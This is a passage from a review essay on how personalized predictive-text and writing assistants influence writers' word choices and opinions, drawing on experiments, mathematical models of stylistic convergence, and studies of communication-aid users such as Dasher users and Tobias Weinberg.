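People whose highlights fed the assistant also read for longer, but Qin and colleagues think this was more to gather material for the AI than to understand the articles. In this group, those who highlighted more tended to accept more suggestions and feel less ownership of the essay.

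The low number of edits may mostly reflect how little the personalized group typed, rather than careless acceptance. Their essays averaged 415 words and were 92% AI text, so they wrote or reworked only about 30 words. The other group wrote or reworked about 150 words of essays that averaged 515. The share of accepted AI words that each person revised didn't differ significantly between the groups. The personalized group relied on the AI for more of the essay, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that they checked each accepted passage less.

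The results are compatible with the gain in ownership that Zhang and colleagues found. A style profile affects how a suggestion sounds, whereas highlights affect which facts and arguments it contains. The experiments also differed greatly in how much of the text the AI wrote. Someone who writes two thirds of a letter may welcome AI sentences that blend in with their own, but someone who writes a twelfth of an essay has little text for the AI's sentences to blend in with. In both experiments, though, people took more text from the personalized assistant.

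### Many writers over a long time

Both of those experiments lasted a single session. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically what could happen to a whole population of writers over many rounds. They represent a writer's style as a set of proportions, such as how often the writer chooses "large" over "big". In the main version of their model, each writer's style changes a little after every round of using an assistant:

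new style = (1 − *α*) × current style + *α* × [(1 − *λ*) × preferred style + *λ* × assistant's style]

The rate *α* is how quickly the writer adapts. The conformity *λ* is how much weight the writer gives to the assistant's style over their own preference, which never changes. The assistant can change too:

new assistant = *β* × current assistant + (1 − *β*) × [*ρ* × this writer's new style + (1 − *ρ*) × everyone's average new style]

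Here *β* is how much of its old style the assistant keeps. The degree of personalization *ρ* is how much of what it learns comes from this one writer.

Suppose Anna prefers "large" 80% of the time and Ben prefers it 40% of the time. They start with an assistant that uses it 20% of the time, and both have a conformity of 0.5 and a rate of 0.2.

If the assistant never changes, Anna eventually settles at 50%, the midpoint between her preference and the assistant's style. She covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each round, so she goes from 80% to 74%, then to 69%, and so on. Ben settles at 30%.

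If the developers keep retraining one shared assistant on what Anna and Ben write, it loses its original style and ends up at 60%, the average of their preferences. Anna then settles at 70% and Ben at 50%.

With personalized assistants and a *ρ* of 0.5, Anna's assistant settles at 67% and Ben's at 53%. Anna herself ends up at 73% and Ben himself at 47%. If each assistant learns only from its own user, both writers return to their preferences.

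| | Anna | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Shared assistant, fixed | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Shared assistant, retrained | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Half personalized | 73% | 47% | 27 points |
| Fully personalized | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

Thejaswi and colleagues prove the general pattern for any number of writers who conform equally. Under either kind of shared assistant, the differences between writers shrink to 1 − *λ* times their original size. With personalized assistants, they shrink to (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *ρλ*) times their original size, a larger fraction whenever there is any personalization and any conformity. Retraining a shared assistant moves the whole group without changing the differences between its members, but it can still reduce steering. In the example, it cuts the average distance between what people write and what they prefer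 from 20 points to 10.

These results are theorems about equations, and the researchers didn't observe any real writers. In their simulations, the diversity of 100 invented writers roughly tripled as *ρ* went from 0 to 1. Nobody knows what a typical person's conformity is, or whether people adapt in this way.

The equations also assume that writers conform just as much to a personalized assistant as to a shared one, which leaves out the second prediction, that people will accept more from an assistant that sounds like them. Including it can reverse the result. If half-personalized assistants raised Anna's and Ben's conformity from 0.5 to 0.8, she would settle at 67% and he at 53%, only 13 points apart. The break-even point is a conformity of two thirds, which is a third higher than 0.5. In the experiment with style profiles, personalization increased the assistant's share of the text by about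 a sixth. In the one with highlights, it increased the acceptance rate by more than half. Both experiments measured acceptance in a single session rather than long-run conformity, but increases of that size make it hard to assume that personalization preserves variety.

The equations also can't produce the exaggeration found in the one-writer loop for Dasher, where a 60/40 preference grew to 69/31. That preference grew because the predictions multiplied the writer's own odds. In the equations, a writer's style is always an average of existing styles, and an average can't be more extreme than its most extreme input. Whether a fully personalized assistant is harmless or exaggerates a writer's habits depends on which description is closer to the truth for real writers, and that is an empirical question.

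In another part of the paper, Thejaswi and colleagues let writers choose how much to conform to a fixed shared assistant. Conforming makes a writer easier to read, but it also makes everyone else less distinctive by comparison. If people value being distinctive, anyone who conforms at all conforms more than would be best for the group, because they don't consider this effect on others.

Chance can also remove rare expressions, even when nobody prefers the common ones. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied simple models, related to Dasher's, that learn from a shared body of text and then add to it. If a word makes up a proportion *p* of the text and a model generates *M* new words, the chance that the word never appears among them is (1 − *p*)^*M*. A word used once in every 1,000 words therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000. If that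 batch completely replaces the old text, a missing word is lost permanently. Riis found that the outcome also depends on what people choose to publish, since rewarding quality or novelty can preserve richer text. The same arithmetic suggests that a personal assistant should learn from a long history of its user's writing, because a few weeks of email will lack many words that the user knows and likes.

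Some evidence from real writers fits the case of a shared assistant. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compares the abstracts of research papers with versions revised by GPT. After ChatGPT's release, the abstracts of researchers who had adopted GPT grew more similar to the revised versions, while those of other researchers stayed about as similar as before. This doesn't show that the adopters' own style had changed, because GPT may already have revised their abstracts, and revising them again wouldn't change much.

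### When a system exaggerates what it learned

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed experimentally that a system can learn a small human bias, amplify it and pass it on. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled the groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

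Another 50 people then did the task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. They had said "more sad" half of the time beforehand, and with the classifier this rose to 56% on average and 61% by the end. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that group of faces, so people had changed how they judged and weren't just copying. Their answers didn't shift significantly when they saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's.

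The classifier enlarged the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every group as "more sad". If nothing in the picture helps to predict the answer, the best guess is always the more common one.

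A personalized inline suggestion may well resemble what the writer would most often have written, but it leaves out the variety in their writing. Suppose someone ends 53% of their emails with "Best wishes" and 47% with "Kind regards", and nothing in the email indicates which they will use. An assistant that shows only its most likely suggestion will offer "Best wishes" every time, even if its model of that person is perfect. Dasher would show both, in boxes of nearly the same size.

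The later steps carry over less well to writing, which none of the experiments involved. The questions about faces had right answers, so it was reasonable for people to learn from a system they thought was more accurate. Fewer people would defer to a program about how they like to end an email. The classifier also learned from one group and influenced another, which is more like a shared assistant than a personal one. The researchers never retrained it on the second group's answers to see whether the bias kept growing.

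Learning from a system can also help people. In a second task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Practising with an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and practising with a biased one made their estimates more biased. The two algorithms changed people's answers by about the same amount, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An assistant that reliably corrects someone's spelling might similarly improve their spelling when they write without it.

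### Three months with a model of oneself

The closest thing to a long-term study of a personalized assistant follows Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech. He has a disease that affects his speech, and for more than a decade he has talked to people by typing on his phone and showing them the screen. In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), he describes saving all of the nearly 20,000 messages he typed in face-to-face conversations over seven months. The team then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on them, and he used it for three months. It offered to continue his sentence almost every time he finished a word.

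He accepted a suggestion in only 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), most often a single word. The model was best at explaining his research, and it switched between English and Argentine Spanish much as he does. It was nearly useless when he was helping a friend debug code. He once accepted "and later analyzed the themes in the responses" because it was accurate and helpful, although he hadn't meant to say it. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.9 out of 5.

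In his diary, however, he wrote that the model was "subtly steering dialogue in specific directions", towards familiar patterns and vocabulary, and narrowing his expression. He accepted so little of the suggested text that it probably didn't have much of this effect. Reading the suggestions might have influenced him, since they were on the screen nearly all the time, or he may have been describing what the model offered more than what he went on to say. The team didn't compare his messages with the ones he had written before.

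The clearest change came before the model existed. Within two weeks of starting to save his conversations, Weinberg noticed that he was swearing less and holding back dark jokes, partly because he didn't want a model to learn them. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. Later, the team filtered out more of what he didn't want the model to repeat. This resembles the control Blackwell describes, but Weinberg exercised it indirectly, by changing his own conversations. The model therefore learned from a politer version of Weinberg than the one who would use it, and even very accurate predictions would have favoured that version.

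Weinberg and colleagues describe training the model only once, so their study can't show whether a loop develops when an assistant keeps learning from text it has influenced. The participant was also an unusually fast user of a communication aid, at about 31 words a minute without suggestions, and lost very little by ignoring a suggestion. For someone who writes with a single switch, typing an alternative to a familiar-sounding sentence could take minutes.

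## How design can reduce steering, and what that costs users

Turning predictions off would stop them from influencing what anyone writes. This would slow someone with a full keyboard only a little, but it would slow people who write with their eyes, breath or one switch much more. The position paper *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) notes that some text-based communication aids produce about two words a minute. At that speed a ten-word sentence takes five minutes, and a program that offers the whole sentence can save nearly all of that time.

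### What people who use communication aids want

For *At times avuncular and cantankerous, with the reflexes of a mongoose* (2016), Kane, Morris and colleagues interviewed seven people with ALS, six of them with a partner, relative or caregiver present. When the researchers asked one man how his communication aid could improve, he put speed first and the ability to express sarcasm second. Another said he sometimes asked himself "Is what I have to say worth that much effort?" and usually decided it wasn't.

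A man who could still talk gave the clearest account of how effort can change someone's choice of words. He had been a "wordsmith", but stiff muscles now forced him to swap words. At the doctor's, he would say a word he didn't want because he could say it smoothly, and people got the wrong idea. He was well aware of the swaps and had grieved over them. His account supports the choice model's assumption that people will take an easier word over a better one if the better one is hard enough to produce. It isn't evidence about predictions, because no language model was involved.

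Other participants insisted on exact text. One woman went back to fix every misspelling, though her husband thought leaving them would save her a lot of frustration. One man typed "werk" because his device pronounced it more naturally than "work". Spellings like that make word prediction and autocorrect less useful.

Newer aids can write much more of the message. Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, had 12 users try live suggestions from a large language model for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. Participants thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style. Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, adds that the suggestions could be too formal, and that users take pride in writing their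 own words because that is how they show their personality. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), users and practitioners similarly worry that AI will make different people's messages sound alike.

Jokes are a hard test of the trade-off between control and speed, because a late joke loses its point. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024), five users made jokes in role-played conversations using experimental programs. One program wrote a joke automatically from a transcript of the conversation. Three others let the user choose keywords or remarks from the conversation for the joke to build on. The researchers concluded that people will give up control for speed when timing is critical, and some participants favoured the automatic program.

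The program that let users select remarks got the best ratings for timing and for matching what they meant. It took more clicks, but users didn't have to wait for a suitable joke to turn up. But they also rated it least helpful, partly because two of them had trouble scrolling through the conversation with their input devices. These ratings come from five people and don't show how the jokes differed from what the participants would have said unaided.

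According to *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025), users of communication aids put control ahead of timing in most cases, so *Why So Serious?* may describe an exception. *SocializeChat* (2025) describes a program that bases its suggestions on the user's own memories, and most of its users didn't mind that it was slower than speech. When a suggestion misstated something about their lives, some users corrected it and others accepted it as socially adequate. Accepting it is a clear case of steered content, but a user who was satisfied with the result might never report it.

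Frisch and colleagues suggest that a program could offer more of its longer predictions as its user tires, because tired users may accept them more readily. This would save the user effort, but it would also present whole sentences when the user is least able to write an alternative. Frisch and colleagues also suggest reducing the language model's weight when the user makes many corrections. This should prevent errors, but it wouldn't detect steering towards wording that the user finds acceptable, because the user wouldn't correct it.

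### Limiting the delay in Dasher

Dasher could limit how long any letter takes by guaranteeing every character a minimum height. Suppose it has 32 characters and divides a share *s* of the display equally among them, leaving the rest to the language model. Then

new probability = (1 − *s*) × model's probability + *s*/32

With a share of 5%, even a letter that the model gives almost no probability gets at least 0.05/32 = 1/640, so it takes at most 9.3 bits. In the earlier "thx" example, the first x would take 9.3 bits instead of 14.0, which saves the breath user 1.9 seconds. The k in "werk" could also take fewer bits.

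In return, letters that the model predicts well take slightly longer to write. Their probabilities shrink to about 95% of what they were, which adds at most −log₂ 0.95 = 0.07 bits per letter. For ordinary text, at 2 bits per character, this increases writing time by less than 4%.

The loss is proportionally much larger for phrases the user repeats. Suppose Dasher has learned "please turn the television off" so well that it gives each of the 30 characters a probability of 0.98. The equal share then increases the information needed to write the phrase from 0.9 bits to 3.0. The time needed rises from 0.3 seconds to 1.2 for the breath user, and from 4 seconds to 14 at the speed of the people who steered by brain signals.

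The equal share barely reduces steering between ordinary words. Suppose a writer is choosing between "start" and "begin", which are equally long. The model gives "s" a probability of 8% and "b" 2%, and the later letters of both words are almost certain. "Begin" then takes 2.0 bits more than "start" without the equal share and 1.9 bits more with it. With a pull strength of 0.5, a writer with no preference would choose "start" 67% of the time without the equal share and 66% with it.

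If the words are "big" and "large", with the same probabilities, the equal share makes matters slightly worse. "Large" has two more letters, and each of them now takes a little longer. Larger shares exaggerate all these effects:

| Share divided equally | Most bits for one letter | Repeated request, breath user | Extra bits for "begin" over "start" | Extra bits for "large" over "big" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
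| None | No fixed limit | 0.3 seconds | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 9.3 | 1.2 seconds | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 42% | 6.3 | 9.4 seconds | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 60 seconds | 0 | 10.0 |

With a 42% share, every possible next letter would be at least 10 pixels tall on a 768-pixel screen, so the writer could read them all. With a 5% share, the smallest box is about one pixel tall. A small share therefore makes names, abbreviations and odd spellings quicker to reach but no easier to see.

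Users can also control some of what Dasher learns by deleting passages from their personal file or, as Ace Centre's documentation notes, loading example text. If Dasher stopped learning altogether, it could no longer exaggerate a writer's habits more and more. But going without learning added about 0.3 bits per character on the Enron emails in Vertanen's slides, roughly four times the most that a 5% equal share can add. The wording of the supplied text would also keep its influence indefinitely.

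A compromise would be to train Dasher only on text the user wrote by other means. Dasher could still predict the names of the user's friends, and the writer with a 60/40 preference for "large" would stay at 65% instead of rising to 69%. But people who do all their writing with Dasher have no such text, except perhaps from before they became ill.

### Changing what assistants show

General warnings about bias didn't reduce the shift in opinions, so it makes sense to look at changes to the suggestions themselves. Each one targets a different kind of steering:

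| Change to the assistant | Steering it could reduce | What the user gives up | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several contrasting suggestions | Towards one topic or position | Reading time and screen space | Comparisons of texts, but indirect |
| Words instead of sentences | Towards claims the writer hadn't planned | Speed, because each sentence takes more selections | Comparisons of texts |
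| Suggestions on request, or after planning | Towards ideas that interrupt the writer's own | An extra action, or early help with ideas | Comparisons of texts for planning, one user's experience for timing |
| Required input from the writer | Towards text accepted without thought | Most of the time saved | Informal impressions |
| Controls over what the assistant learned | Towards old or exaggerated habits | Accuracy, and time spent on upkeep | One user's diary and logs |

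A keyboard can show more suggestions without showing a different kind of word. In a simulation Vertanen reports, a keyboard that offered one word could save 46.2% of keystrokes, one that offered three could save 56.6%, and one that offered ten could save 64.5%. The suggestions were the most likely words, and the simulation didn't count reading time. The keyboard in the captioning experiment also showed three likely words, and captions still became more predictable.

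The variety of suggestions may matter more than their number. In Padmakumar and He's study, writers always saw five continuations at a time, but their essays became significantly more alike only with the model whose suggestions resembled one another. The models differed in other ways too, so a proper test would use one model and vary only how much its suggestions differ, for example by pairing a sentence on the benefits of social media with one on its harms. A writer who had already taken a side would have to read both suggestions but could use only one.

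The joke-writing programs give weaker evidence for the same idea. The two that offered several jokes at once ranked first and second for matching what users meant, but they also gave users the most control over the joke's topic.

A single word rarely contains a claim, so suggesting words instead of sentences should protect a writer's argument more than their style. Arnold found that phrase suggestions made writing more predictable than single-word suggestions did, but single words were enough to make people leave colours out of captions. Shorter suggestions also make more work for slow writers. The simulated keyboard saved 60.5% of keystrokes when it offered five words, so a 40-character sentence would still take about 16 selections, while accepting a whole suggested sentence could take one.

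As a compromise, the app that Tobias Weinberg used for three months showed suggestions of up to 55 words and let him accept the text up to any word he chose. In 114 of the 153 messages where he accepted anything, he accepted all the suggested text, about seven words on average. Weinberg and colleagues report 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied greatly, and he may have accepted the most text when the subject was easy to predict. Partial acceptance let him keep unwanted words out of a message, though by then he had usually read them.

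An assistant that offers suggestions only when asked can't interrupt the writer's thinking. Weinberg, who was late for a flight, received 130 suggestions in just over two hours at the airport and rejected them all. But asking for help takes an extra action, which is trivial on a keyboard but not for someone writing with a single switch.

Weinberg and colleagues suggest that the program could use pauses and typing rhythm to work out when help is welcome. A slightly wrong suggestion distracts people who already know what they want to say, while people who are still working it out can build on a suggestion. But people who are still working it out are probably also the easiest to steer, so the suggestions this design removes could be the ones that steer people least. Pauses would also be hard to interpret when someone needs a second to select each letter by eye.

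Planning before seeing suggestions may not be enough to prevent steering either. The story writers in Jo and Raghavan's trial planned first, and their stories were still more alike on most measures. Planning may have limited the effect, but a story plan leaves most of the sentences undecided.

### Making the writer supply more

Arnold, who ran the captioning experiment, has since worked on assistants that can't finish a text without the writer. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) describes two designs for revising a document. In one, the writer asks a chatbot for a revision but gets an empty text box with a few predicted phrases above it. The writer then has to enter the chatbot's answer piece by piece, by tapping phrases or typing.

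In their invented example, a Wikipedia editor is revising an article about a book on group thinking. The box offers "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". When she sees all three, the editor realizes they exaggerate, so she reads the rest of the article and types "a structured" instead. The other design highlights words the writer might want to change and shows a hint of an alternative, but leaves the editing to the writer.

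Arnold and Kim measure how much a tool does for its user by an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = information in the system's output / information in the user's input

A chatbot that turns a one-line prompt into an essay has a high ratio of output to user input. Dasher's ratio is about 1, because its user supplies every bit of the text by steering. When the ratio is low, the writer takes part in every choice, but the predictions can still influence those choices.

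Arnold and Kim acknowledge that their designs are inherently slower, that writers could tap through the suggestions without thinking, and that even writers who think about them may change their opinions. Only the researchers and a few other people had tried the designs, informally. These testers found both designs useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, but not for larger revisions.

Requiring more input makes little sense for someone who writes two words a minute. A program that builds a sentence around a few words from the user might suit them better. The joke-writing programs and the prototype that Valencia and colleagues tested did this in different ways. The user's words determine the subject but leave much of the message open. From "tired" and "party", a program could write an apology for leaving early or a complaint about the noise.

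### Inspecting, resetting and switching off

Weinberg had unusually good control over what his assistant learned, because he helped to build it. He could switch suggestions off with a button and rewrite the model's instructions. Before training, the team filtered out 269 offensive messages from nearly 20,000. The model's suggestions still included his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics, and details of his family history that he had mentioned only once or twice. The filter didn't remove the messages containing these details because they weren't offensive, but whether the details were appropriate to share depended on who was listening.

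Correcting such a model is harder than correcting Dasher. A Dasher user can delete a sentence from a plain text file and restart the program, but deleting a message from Weinberg's records wouldn't change a model already trained on it. The original training cost about $120.

*Aging Up AAC* (2024), which sets out guidelines for communication aids for autistic adults, says that users don't want every conversation recorded and should be able to opt in to data collection. It suggests they might accept less accurate predictions on sensitive subjects if the program explained why.

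The simplest control is to turn suggestions off, but Higgs and colleagues say it isn't clear what effect a movement to turn off predictive text would have. They instead propose keyboards designed to counter the effects of existing predictions. Such a keyboard would also steer its users, but in another direction, and somebody would have to decide which wording to favor.

An on/off button doesn't show users how suggestions changed their writing. Frisch and colleagues propose having users review their own logs and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were and how much control they kept. That would be worth doing, but people may approve of a message they would never have written without the AI. An app could also randomly offer word suggestions on some days and sentence suggestions on others, so that researchers could compare what the same person wrote with each without taking predictions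 away from anyone.
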